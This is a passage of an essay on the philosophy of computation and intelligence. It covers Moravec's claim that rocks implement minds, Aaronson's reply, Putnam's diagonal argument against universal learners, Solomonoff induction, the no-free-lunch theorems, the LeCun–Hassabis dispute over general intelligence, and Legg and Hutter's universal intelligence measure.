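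Aaronson makes the same point about waterfalls. The claim that a waterfall's computation is equivalent to a chess program's is meaningful only if someone can translate between them by a method too weak to play chess by itself. Deep Blue passes this test easily, because a person who reads its moves off a screen and moves the pieces needs to know hardly anything about chess.

Aaronson anticipates the objection that he rules out Moravec's table simply by assuming "reasonable" labels for the waterfall's states. He replies that every computational problem comes with assumptions about how people write down the questions and answers. Finding a number's prime factors would be trivial if people always wrote numbers as lists of their prime factors, but nobody concludes from this that factoring is easy. If the labels already contain the solutions to chess problems, they no longer describe just a waterfall.

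This gives Moravec the cutoff that he couldn't find. A decoding is genuine only if having the object makes the job easier, and one that takes a great deal of work might still pass. Moravec compares strange decodings to translating a foreign language and to breaking the coded radio messages that Germany sent to its U-boats. Translators can't report what a foreigner said without hearing it, and the codebreakers couldn't have located the U-boats without the messages. But a person with the playbook about Ada can tell us all about her without a clock.

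David Manheim's *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* (2024) makes a similar objection with a simpler example, a list of whole numbers. If the first step of a computation is matched with 1, the second with 2, and so on, the list "implements" the computation, but somebody had to run the computation elsewhere to write the table of matches. A reader replied that the table does nothing to move the popcorn, and that a brain presumably has experiences before anyone maps its states. Manheim answered that the computation happened when somebody made the table. He argued that the delay before anyone uses the table matters no more than the milliseconds nerve impulses take to reach his fingers, which doesn't mean that his fingers are doing the thinking.

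Another reader suggested a way to measure how much an object contributes. The reader would record a second of a person's brain activity and a second of a sandstorm as long strings of 0s and 1s. The measure is the length of the shortest program that prints the brain's string using the sandstorm's string, divided by the length of the shortest program that prints the brain's string without it. A result near 0 would suggest that the sandstorm was doing what the brain did. The reader expected a result near 1, but worried that somebody still has to choose how to turn brains and sand into digits.

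### Minds that observe themselves

Moravec doesn't dispute that finding such an interpretation takes work. He compares the set of all interpretations to a library containing every possible book in alphabetical order. Finding a particular book means choosing its first letter, then its second, and so on to the end, which takes as much effort as writing it. The library as a whole contains no information. He admits that the minds in rocks may likewise be lost to us for ever among all the interpretations that make no sense.

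But Moravec denies that this makes any difference to the minds, which "make complete sense to themselves". In his view, a conscious being inside a simulation is its own observer and doesn't need an outside decoder. He later put more weight on this point. In the earlier version of the essay, Telepolis' *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, a possible world is only as real as conscious observers "inside or outside" think it is, while in the revision it is "especially" the observers inside who matter.

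This answer works only if there is already a mind in the rock to observe. The original reason for believing in one was that an outsider could in principle decode it, but if Aaronson is right, the mind the outsider found would have come from the decoding table. Platonism gives Moravec a separate reason, since it makes every possible mind real, but those minds would be equally real if there were no rocks.

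Moravec also has to explain why we find ourselves in an orderly world when so many chaotic ones also contain us. He suggests that we should expect to be in the simplest of them. People come across the number 5 in daily life more often than 53,783,425,456, because the longer number needs more digits to be right. In binary, 5 has three digits and the longer number has 36, so three coin tosses will produce the first about one time in eight, while 36 tosses will produce the second about one time in 69 billion. Similarly, Moravec thinks, a universe with a few simple laws and a long history of evolution may be the simplest way to produce minds like ours. He uses this to explain why the laws of physics don't suddenly change, and speculates that when we die we find ourselves in the next simplest world that can contain us.

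Having refused to rank decodings by their cost, then, Moravec does rank worlds by their simplicity. If he ranked decodings in the same way, the ones that find minds in rocks would come near the bottom, because each needs a table about as long as the life it describes. (Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence also gives simpler environments more weight.)

### An argument on the Everything List

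The Everything List is an email discussion group for people interested in the idea that all possible universes exist. In July 1999 Moravec sent it a short version of his argument, titled *Alternate deductive route to the existence of all universes*, and said he had reached the list's central position independently. In September 2010 two list members, Rex Allen and Brent Meeker, disagreed about where Moravec and Putnam had gone wrong.

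Allen argued that intelligence is only a matter of how things seem to us. He wrote that solving a problem correctly is no more impressive than rain falling "correctly", because the laws of nature determine both. Another member objected that intelligence is a characteristic people can detect. Allen asked whether any algorithm could detect it in a large cube of metal, silicon and flashing lights, no matter how obscurely the cube's states encoded its thoughts. He quoted Moravec's passage about decoding and a summary of Putnam's result, and asked what the mistake was. He also quoted Merriam-Webster's definition of intelligence as the ability to use knowledge to manipulate one's environment or to think abstractly, judged by objective standards such as tests.

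Meeker replied that a system is intelligent if it reacts by manipulating its environment to its own advantage. "Intelligence must always be relative to some situation or environment," he wrote. He thought Merriam-Webster had got this right and that Putnam and Moravec had missed it.

The dictionary definition supports Meeker less than he supposed. It gives two alternatives joined by "or", and the second allows something to be intelligent because it can think abstractly, with no environment to manipulate. The mention of tests helps him a little, since a test has to present questions and receive answers. But a test measures the ability, and someone who can think abstractly doesn't lose the ability when there is no test.

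Allen had two answers. The first was that a rock interacts with its environment too. How it absorbs heat or responds to a vibration depends on its inner state, and he thought that the word "manipulate" only adds a suggestion of intention. This is true but doesn't do much damage, because Meeker required the interaction to be to the system's advantage, and it is hard to say what would be to a rock's advantage. (If people may choose a goal for the rock afterwards, it can succeed at lying still.)

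His second, better answer was that anyone who may use a Putnam-style mapping to find a mind in a rock can use another mapping to find an environment for that mind. The playbook about Ada already does this, since it provides both the rain and the woman who hears it and responds sensibly. So even if agents need environments, Moravec's table can supply both the agent and its environment.

Meeker replied, "Sure - but it's not our environment." Allen asked whether our environment was the only one, and whether the mapping that constitutes it was privileged in any way. He added that an environment may exist only relative to an observer, but asked where the observer would then come from.

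### The sealed computer

A thought experiment by Moravec helps to settle whether an intelligent system needs *our* environment. In *Existence as Ascription*, Moravec (1999) assumes that a suitable program could be conscious and that life in a virtual world could be as vivid as life in the physical one. These assumptions allow four kinds of life.

| | Physical world | Virtual world |
|---|---|---|
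| Human mind | An ordinary person | A person connected to a simulation |
| Artificial mind | A program controlling a robot | A program and its world inside one computer |

In the last of these, an experimenter starts the computer and builds a translating box that lets him talk to the mind inside. On the way home he dies in an accident that also destroys the box. The computer keeps running, but nobody suspects that it contains anyone. Years later people find enough of his notes to build another box, and the mind tells them a long story about its life in the meantime.

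If intelligence were relative to our environment, the mind would have stopped being intelligent when the experimenter died and started again when somebody plugged in the new box, without any change to the program. That is very hard to believe, because the mind was observing its virtual world, making plans and carrying them out throughout the interval. Meeker's remark that a mind's environment is "not our environment" therefore can't disqualify the rock, because it would disqualify this mind too.

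The broader claim that intelligence needs some environment still holds. One part of the computer sends actions and another returns observations, and the definition of an environment requires nothing more. It doesn't matter that both parts are inside the same computer, and there is no need to privilege our own environment over the one in there.

The rock lacks a causal connection between the supposed mind and the supposed world. If an engineer opens the sealed computer and changes the bits that represent rain, and the program works as described, the mind will hear the rain stop and put its umbrella away. But if someone crosses out the line in the playbook where Ada hears rain, the next line still has her looking for her umbrella, because the author wrote it that way and the entries in the table don't affect each other.

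Moravec might reply with a longer playbook that includes a version of Ada's day for every kind of weather. But someone would still have to turn to the right page, and a person who did this quickly and accurately enough would be running the simulation without using the clock.

The second translating box also shows how the computer differs from a rock. Two teams using the experimenter's notes should independently get the same life story out of the computer, because the story is in its memory. Two people who each wrote a playbook for a rock would get different stories, with no way to decide between them.

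Moravec says that once we allow interpretations that nobody outside has discovered, we "open the door to all possible interpretations" that contain self-aware observers. But allowing undiscovered interpretations seems different from allowing all possible ones, and the first doesn't imply the second. Nobody knows the code in the sealed computer, but there is one, and people could find it without already knowing the story.

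### Brains in a vat

Putnam had relied on causal contact himself, seven years before he published his theorem about automata. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) he imagined an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. He argued that the ant hasn't drawn a picture of Churchill, since it has never seen him or had any other connection with him, and that resemblance isn't enough to make one thing represent another.

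He applied this to brains that have always been in vats, with a computer supplying their experiences. When such a brain thinks "there is a tree", it can't be thinking about real trees, because neither it nor anyone it has learned from has ever had contact with one. At best, its word "tree" refers to the tree in the image, or to the feature of the program that regularly produces the experience. Putnam concluded that such a brain couldn't truly think "I am a brain in a vat", since its word "vat" wouldn't refer to vats.

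If he was right, the mind in Moravec's sealed computer is thinking about the bits that produce its rain, and those bits are as real as our rain. It is thinking about an environment it is in contact with, though not ours. Ada is much worse off, because nothing in the clock produces her experience of rain, and so her word "rain" has nothing there to refer to.

Putnam's argument is about meaning, however, which is separable from intelligence. A brain in a vat might be excellent at getting what it wants from its simulated world even if philosophers disagree about what its words refer to. Philosophers also dispute whether all thought needs causal contact with its objects. Mathematicians, for example, seem to think about numbers without any such contact. Moravec, who believes that minds and numbers exist in the same way, would presumably begin his reply with this example.

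We can make the test harder by removing the virtual world. Suppose the sealed computer contains only a mind that proves theorems and doesn't act on anything. By the second half of the dictionary definition, it could be intelligent. Meeker might say that the theorems are its environment, but using the word that broadly leaves his claim nearly empty. His better reply is the weaker form of the existence claim, which requires only facts about what the system would do in various environments. For example, the mind would give a proof if someone attached a translating box and asked for one.

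But a rock could also answer if the box contained a complete set of proofs. Meeker was right that Putnam and Moravec had left out the environment, but adding it excludes the rock only if we also restrict how people connect the rock to it, for example with Aaronson's rule that the translation mustn't be able to do the job alone.

### Agents and observers

Allen's last question, whether an environment exists only relative to an observer, resembles a long-standing view about goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett says people can predict what a thing will do from different "stances". They take the physical stance when they use the laws of physics and what they know about how the thing is made. They take the intentional stance when they treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do what its beliefs and desires make sensible.

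Matuschak's *Rich Sutton - The Definition of Intelligence* summarises how Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, filled a gap in John McCarthy's definition of intelligence, which mentions goals but doesn't explain what it is to have one. Sutton proposed that a system has a goal when outcomes are a more useful guide to its behaviour than mechanisms are. Someone who lives in a house may find it useful to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms warm, while a technician repairing it would find it more useful to think about the wiring. Whether a system has a goal therefore depends partly on who is observing it. Moravec similarly recommends a "has a mind" interpretation to people talking to a robot and a "mindless mechanism" interpretation to the engineer working on its insides.

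Orseau, McGill and Legg turned the idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (2018). (Shane Legg also defined intelligence with Hutter.) They call a system a device if the observer describes it directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by a goal it pursues. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The part of the go program AlphaGo that picks moves is easier to describe as an agent. Although it only reacts to the board, its mechanism is a vast list of numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

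The observer begins by giving each hypothesis a probability of one half. Let M_d be the probability that the observed outputs would occur, given the inputs, if the system were a device, averaged over all the devices the observer considers. Let M_g be the same for agents. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

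Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends on what is directly in front of it and on its last move. These have 24 combinations, with four possible moves for each, which makes 4²⁴, or nearly 300 trillion, devices before allowing for occasional lapses. An agent tries to reach one of the four balloons and usually, though not always, takes a best step towards it. Some of the results, converted into odds, are as follows.

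| Path of the triangle | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

Something can be an agent without being efficient. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so getting there, even by a roundabout route, was strong evidence of wanting to get there.

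Two observers can see every move, calculate correctly and still disagree about whether something is an agent. In another path, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned around and went to the green one. An observer who allowed for agents that change their minds concluded that the triangle was an agent, with odds of more than 100 trillion to 1. For an observer who assumed that agents stick to one goal, the figures from Orseau and colleagues favour a device by about a trillion to 1.

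Running time matters here too. If the observer considers every possible program and ignores how long programs take to run, a device can contain a complete planner, so describing any agent as a device takes only a fixed number of extra bits. That leaves little difference between agents and devices. To restore it, Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for running time, then adjusting the penalty for agents so that not everything starts to look like an agent.

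Their method alone can't deal with Moravec's rock, because they assume that the observer already knows which system to consider and what its inputs and outputs are. An observer who could label the rock's vibrations freely could interpret them as the moves of a triangle heading for the magenta balloon.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that choices of this sort can't be avoided. They use a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They claim that the observer has to make a decision before judging whether each condition is met, and they call the four decisions together a reference frame.

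In the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, the stick might be part of the agent or part of the environment, depending on what the person is doing. Whether a thing is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model of it. Behaviour does even less to settle what a thing's goals are. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° might have the goal of doing so, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. An observer can also say that a thermostat adapts because its output changes with the temperature, or that it doesn't because it follows the same rule every day.

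These examples show that people have to make choices before they can identify an agent. Abel and colleagues also claim that the choices are arbitrary, which is less convincing. They mention Dennett's idea that some ways of describing a system predict more than others, and if that's right, some frames are better than others. The comparison with physics is also incomplete so far. A passenger and someone on the platform disagree about how fast a suitcase on a train is moving, but a simple formula converts one answer into the other. Abel and colleagues offer no such formula for agency, and they say they haven't yet defined a frame mathematically or proved their main claim. They also leave open whether intelligence requires agency, so their conclusion about agents doesn't automatically apply to intelligence.

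Their argument bears most directly on Allen's question when it deals with the boundary. Whatever is outside the boundary is the environment, so moving the boundary changes the environment, and to that extent an environment is relative to an observer. This is different from saying that intelligence is relative to an environment. Once the boundary and the goal are fixed, how well a person does in their environment, with or without a stick, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

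Allen's worry about where the observer comes from would be serious if observers had to be agents, because each observer would need another to make it an agent, and so on forever. Moravec saw a similar regress, in which an interpretation has meaning only inside a world that depends on a further interpretation, and he stopped it by declaring that every interpretation is a reality in its own right. Orseau and colleagues' solution assumes less. Their observer is a procedure that a computer could carry out, and the result it would give is a fact about the system even if nobody runs it.

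In the sealed computer, for example, one could draw the boundary between the part of the memory that holds the mind and the part that holds its virtual world, and record everything that passes between them. Given a suitable list of possible goals, the calculation would presumably favour an agent, even during the years when nobody knew anyone was inside. With the rock, one would first have to use Moravec's table to decide where the mind stopped and its world began.

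## Why no computable learner succeeds in every environment

The self-correcting thermostat ranked first of the three however the two rooms were weighted, because it could detect which room it was in. If some learner could do this for every environment, then after an initial period of learning it would do about as well as any rival anywhere, so the ranking claim would fail for every comparison that included it. In 1963, Hilary Putnam proved that no computer program can be such a learner.

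### Carnap's degrees of confirmation

Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who worked mainly on inductive logic from 1942 until his death in 1970. Deductive logic has definite rules for when some statements guarantee the truth of another. Carnap wanted equally definite rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis it doesn't guarantee. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, he measured this "degree of confirmation" as a probability, and he thought it could serve as a fair betting rate.

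Suppose a machine releases four balls, each of which may or may not be red, so that there are 16 possible outcomes. Carnap required outcomes with the same number of red balls to have the same probability, whichever balls are red. This sorts the outcomes into five groups, from no red balls to four, with 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 members. One of Carnap's measures gives each group a probability of 1/5 and divides it equally among the members. The chance that the first ball is red is then 1/2, and the chance that the first two are both red is 1/3, so after one red ball the chance of another is 2/3. In general, if k of the first n balls were red, the chance that the next one is red is

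(k + 1) / (n + 2).

Somebody who follows this rule learns from experience. After 98 red balls in a row, they assign a 99% chance to the next ball being red. But Carnap's requirement makes the order of the balls irrelevant, so they can't learn any pattern that depends on order.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam set out to show in *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic* (1963, reprinted in 1979) that no definition of degree of confirmation could do as well as a reasonably good human judge. His proof was fairly complicated, but the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg gives a version in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that takes only a few lines.

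Let 1 stand for a red ball and 0 for any other. We can build a sequence that defeats Carnap's rule by making each bit 0 if the rule puts the chance of a 1 above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The first six bits are as follows.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the rule gives to a 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| Next bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chance the rule gave to that bit | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |

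The sequence alternates, which a child would soon notice, but Carnap's rule never gives the bit that comes next more than a 50% chance, however long the sequence goes on. It does worse than a person who ignores the balls and says "50%" every time. That person gives these six bits a probability of 1/64, while the rule's chances in the bottom row multiply to 1/140.

A better predictor might look at the latest bit, find what followed that bit the last time it appeared, and predict the same again (or 0 if the bit is new). On the alternating sequence it makes two mistakes and none after that. But if we always choose the opposite of what it predicts, we get 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on, which settles into alternating pairs. This sequence is also easy to describe, and the improved predictor gets every bit of it wrong. A predictor with a longer memory would learn the pairs, but the same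 procedure would then produce another sequence that it always gets wrong.

Putnam argued that an ideal learner must be computable and must eventually learn to predict every computable pattern, and that no learner can do both. Given any computable predictor, a program can work out each prediction and output the bit the predictor considers less likely. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns to predict it, so it fails the second condition.

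Anyone with a copy of the predictor can calculate the sequence's bits in advance and write them down, so the sequence doesn't have to react to the predictor. In terms of agents and environments, the agent's actions have no effect on this environment, and another agent that just prints the same list scores perfectly in it.

Carnap replied that he hadn't designed his published methods for ordered sequences. For those he would consider only "laws of finite span", on which the next ball depends on a fixed number of balls just before it. This excludes Putnam's example, the law that the balls in prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, explains that Putnam took Carnap to be aiming at a "universal learning machine". According to Sterkenburg,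 Putnam included laws like the one about primes because the methods people already use can establish them, so any adequate reconstruction of those methods must be able to do so too.

Carnap's restriction solves the mathematical problem. A program can list all the exact laws of finite span, so a learner that worked through the list and dropped each law that failed would eventually reach the right one. The sequence that defeats this learner obeys no law on the list. A computable learner can therefore succeed in every environment within a suitable range, as long as someone specifies the range.

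Putnam thought scientists could escape his argument. They propose hypotheses over time and use the earliest one that still fits the data, so they will eventually settle on the true one if anyone proposes it. Otherwise, he complained, science "could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)". Sterkenburg replies that this method depends on an outside supply of hypotheses, and that no program could supply all the computable ones. If Putnam's scientists are allowed such a supply, Carnap's method can be allowed it too. People would escape the argument only if human inventiveness were incomputable, and it is hard to see how anyone could find that out.

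### Solomonoff's predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of program length, proposed a predictor that does learn every computable pattern. It averages the predictions of weighted hypotheses. In an example with three hypotheses, "every bit is 1" starts with a weight of 1/4, "the bits alternate, starting with 1" with 1/4, and "the bits are tosses of a fair coin" with 1/2. The sequence 101010 rules out the first hypothesis. The alternating hypothesis gave those six bits a probability of 1, and the coin hypothesis gave them 1/64. Multiplying by the starting weights gives 1/4 and 1/128, a ratio of 32 to 1, so the averaged probability that the next bit is 1 is 65/66.

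Sterkenburg proves a limit on how much worse this method can do than any one of its hypotheses. He scores each prediction by its logarithmic loss, which is 1 if the prediction gave the actual next bit a probability of 1/2, 2 if it gave that bit a probability of 1/4, and so on. If a hypothesis starts with weight w, the average's total loss never exceeds that hypothesis's loss by more than −log₂w, on any sequence of any length. The alternating hypothesis started with a weight of 1/4, so the average's total loss can exceed its loss by at most 2. For a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million, the limit is about 20.

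Since adding hypotheses does little harm, a learner could try to average over every computable one. The average would then converge on the right predictions for any computable pattern. By Putnam's argument, this average can't be computable, because no program can list all the computable hypotheses. Suppose a program could list exactly those programs that answer every question. Someone could then write a new program whose answer to question 1 differs from program 1's, whose answer to question 2 differs from program 2's, and so on down the diagonal of the table, which gives diagonal arguments their name. The new program also answers every question but differs from every program on the list, so the list is incomplete.

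Solomonoff and, more rigorously, Leonid Levin got around this by including programs that may never produce an answer. A program can list all of these by writing out every possible program. In Levin's version, we feed random bits to a universal machine, and the probability of a sequence is the chance that the machine's output begins with it. Sequences with short programs therefore get more probability, though how much depends on the machine. A computer can approach this probability from below by running more programs for longer, but it cannot determine how far below the true value its estimate still is.

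Whether Solomonoff's predictor counts as a universal learning machine depends partly on what such a machine has to do. If it has to find the truth about any world, its success depends on the assumption that the world is computable. The statistician Mark Schervish questioned that assumption, joking that nature, as far as he knew, wasn't under the same computational restrictions as statisticians. Sterkenburg prefers the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's more modest aim of succeeding whenever any learning machine would. Solomonoff's predictor seems to achieve this if the learning machines are all the predictors whose probabilities a computer can approach from below, because it belongs to that class and never does much worse than any other member.

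Sterkenburg finds that Solomonoff's predictions fall outside the class that was supposed to contain them. Each prediction is a ratio, the probability of the sequence with a 1 added divided by the probability of the sequence so far. A computer can approach both probabilities from below, but their ratio may rise or fall along the way. For example, early estimates of 0.10 and 0.20 give the next 1 a chance of 50%, and later estimates of 0.12 and 0.40 give it 30%. The predictions are therefore harder to compute than the probabilities behind them. If we widen the class to include them, a version of Putnam's argument applies to the wider class, and Sterkenburg shows that the same happens at every further level.

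In practice, anyone who wants a prediction has to stop the calculation. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and there is a sequence it never learns. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg concludes that the advice to approximate Solomonoff's ideal amounts to little more than considering as many hypotheses as possible, and that it is more useful to think about which assumptions a learning method makes.

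### The no-free-lunch theorems

Putnam's argument produces one sequence that a given predictor can't learn. The no-free-lunch theorems, which the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert published in 1996, concern total successes and failures across all possible environments.

Suppose there are three mushrooms, A, B and C, and each is either edible or poisonous, so there are eight possible labellings. Two foragers learn the truth about A and B and have to guess about C. The first guesses that C is the same as A and B if they match, and guesses "edible" if they differ. The second always guesses the opposite of the first.

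| A and B | Majority forager says C is | Right if the labelling is | Contrary forager says C is | Right if the labelling is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both edible | Edible | EEE | Poisonous | EEP |
| Edible, poisonous | Edible | EPE | Poisonous | EPP |
| Poisonous, edible | Edible | PEE | Poisonous | PEP |
| Both poisonous | Poisonous | PPP | Edible | PPE |

Every forager, however she decides, guesses correctly about C in exactly four of the eight labellings. Whatever she has seen of A and B, two labellings still fit, one with C edible and one with C poisonous. She makes the same guess in both, so she is right in only one.

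Wolpert proved that this holds far more generally. A learner's expected error on cases it has not seen, averaged over every possible way of labelling them, is one half. He concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. For example, a standard way to choose between methods is cross-validation, which tests each on data held back from training and picks the one that does best. Averaged over all labellings, this works no better than picking the method that does worst.

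*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example in which even the spread of results is the same for every prediction method. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on earlier days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one.

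In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready extended the idea to searching for the best option in a set. For example, if each of three closed boxes may or may not contain a coin, there are eight possible arrangements. Whatever order a person opens the boxes in, she finds her first coin in the first box she opens in four arrangements, in the second box in two, and in the third box in one. In the remaining arrangement, all the boxes are empty.

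### Does every labelling count equally?

These results depend on giving every labelling the same weight. With equal weights, learning that mushrooms A and B are edible leaves the chance that C is edible at one half, as would learning that a thousand others are edible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote earlier critics who called this a universe "in which learning is impossible". It isn't surprising that no learning method is better than another there.

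Suppose that similar mushrooms tend to be alike, so that "all edible" and "all poisonous" each have a probability of 30%, and the other six labellings share the remaining 40% equally. The majority forager is now right 73% of the time and the contrary one 27%. If the two labellings in which C is the odd one out have the 30% probabilities instead, the figures swap. As with the ordinary and reversed thermostats, which forager does better depends on the probabilities of the environments.

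Wolpert expressed this as a formula, which he restated in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). The formula uses two lists of numbers, each with an entry for every possible target. A learning algorithm's performance depends on the sum you get by multiplying corresponding entries and adding up the results. Roughly, one list describes the algorithm and the other describes the world, and the algorithm does well to the extent that the two match.

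Wolpert claimed that nobody can justify preferring one algorithm without making an assumption about the world, not that all algorithms are equally good in practice. He added that weighting learning problems unequally doesn't help, because for every set of weights that favours one algorithm, another set favours its rival, and averaging over all the sets makes the two algorithms equal again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this averaging is itself an assumption of equal weights. They see no reason to think that learning problems arise with any fixed probabilities, let alone equal ones, so they put the burden of proof on Wolpert.

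This argument seems right, but it doesn't show what the world is like. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that the problems people care about share a lot of structure. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. There are far fewer short programs than strings, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string. Weighting all possible data equally therefore treats nearly all of it as noise, but Goldblum and colleagues point out that such data are extremely rare in practice.

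Giving simpler environments more weight, as Legg and Hutter do, avoids the no-free-lunch theorems but not Putnam's argument. A program can print a sequence that a predictor can't learn by running the predictor and choosing the opposite of each bit it predicts. That program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so a simple predictor fails on a simple sequence, as Carnap's rule failed on 101010. A very complicated predictor may fail only on sequences that nobody would come across unless someone built them on purpose.

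### Better without a best

Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker conclusion that doesn't need equal weights. For any rule that goes from data alone to a conclusion, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other rule does well. This rules out a universal learner but allows some learners to be better than others. The philosopher Gordon Belot, whose results they describe, proved for several kinds of prediction that every computable learner has a rival that succeeds wherever it does and elsewhere too. Belot calls this "better-but-no-best". He also proved that every learner has an "evil twin", which succeeds only where the learner fails.

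One learner can still be better than another. For example, we can improve Carnap's rule by averaging it with the alternating hypothesis, giving each a weight of one half. By the bound on averages, the combined predictor's total loss on any sequence is at most 1 more than that of Carnap's rule. On 100 alternating bits, it loses at most 1, while Carnap's rule loses about 103. Putnam's procedure defeats the combined predictor too, so it isn't the best possible, but only a strange choice of environments would make Carnap's rule preferable.

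The theorems prove that no computable learner succeeds in every environment. One learner may still be better than another in the environments that occur, or even in nearly all of them, and whether it is better is an empirical question. Goldblum and colleagues think that neural networks suit the structure of real problems well. Sterkenburg describes evidence from Mingard and colleagues (2025), who set a network's parameters at random and found that it computed functions with short descriptions far more often than complicated ones. Sterkenburg considers this only an interesting starting point. A preference for functions that are simple by one particular measure is still a bias, and someone has to find out which data it suits.

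He and Grünwald also think that many standard methods avoid the problem because the user supplies a model, meaning a set of hypotheses to consider, as well as data. Theorists can then prove that the method does about as well as that set allows. Such a proof doesn't show whether the user chose a good set, so the method's merits are relative to a stated assumption, much as a test score is relative to a stated task distribution.

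### General or universal?

In December 2025 two of the best-known people in artificial intelligence argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, dismissed the idea as "complete BS", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) had already quoted him as saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", because even human intelligence is very specialised. He was willing to talk about rat-level, cat-level or human-level intelligence instead.

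Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence" and that brains are "in fact extremely general".

If "general" means "universal", LeCun is right, as a simple count shows. Suppose a creature sorts what it sees into yes and no using 60 features, each present or absent. There are 2⁶⁰ possible combinations of features, so writing down an arbitrary way of sorting them takes more than a billion billion bits. A brain or computer that could store a million billion bits could represent almost none of the possible ways of sorting them. Since 60 features is very few, it would have to specialise in its other tasks too.

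*Human ≠ AGI* counts an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, and argues that humans aren't general because there are capabilities we will never have. But by Putnam's argument, no computable agent meets this definition, because for each one there is a sequence that it can't learn and that a trivial program can print. The definition therefore can't help us compare the machines we have, since it excludes every possible machine.

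Hassabis is therefore right that the theorems don't count against general intelligence in the ordinary sense. Someone who speaks forty languages is an extraordinary linguist, even though there are infinitely many possible languages that nobody speaks. But humans wrote most of the task lists on which humans look extremely general. A list that included multiplying 20-digit numbers mentally or finding insects in the dark by their echoes would make us look more specialised. LeCun seems to measure people against all possible tasks and Hassabis against the tasks that arise in the world, so they could agree about what brains can do and still disagree about the word "general".

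LeCun returned to the subject in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026), which urges researchers to stop aiming at artificial general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence* reports Goldfeder and colleagues' complaint that definitions limited to what humans can do aren't general, while others, including Hassabis's, are inconsistent or impossible to measure. They sort existing definitions by the range of tasks covered and by whether they are based on performing tasks or learning them. The Decoder notes that Hassabis and Elon Musk had already objected that similar arguments confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence.

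The objection partly answers the complaint about human-limited definitions, since a range of tasks can be wide without being unlimited. The emphasis on adapting is more useful, because it separates a system like Deep Blue from one that could cope if the rules of chess changed. But the theorems still apply, because they are about learning. No system can adapt to everything, so anyone claiming that a system adapts better than people also needs to list the tasks and state how much data and time each learner gets.

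## Legg and Hutter's score over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter score an agent on every environment that a computer program can describe, rather than on a list of tasks. They outlined their measure in a short paper in 2005 and developed it in *Universal Intelligence* two years later. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and the measure expresses each part of that definition mathematically to give every agent a single number.

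### The formula

The Legg-Hutter score of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent's policy and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which determines its weight. The sum Σ adds up weight times expected reward over all computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1.

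An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward from the history so far. Computable environments can therefore involve chance. In Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, both will land heads in 64% of rounds, and a good agent will learn to guess two.

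As it stands, this game breaks the rule about total reward. Anyone who plays for ever wins an infinite amount, however badly they guess, so players' totals can't be used to compare them. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards. If each cycle of delay reduces a reward's value by 5%, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 ten cycles ahead and about 0.004 a hundred ahead. But an agent judged this way has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, and any other fixed rate would also favour some particular degree of patience.

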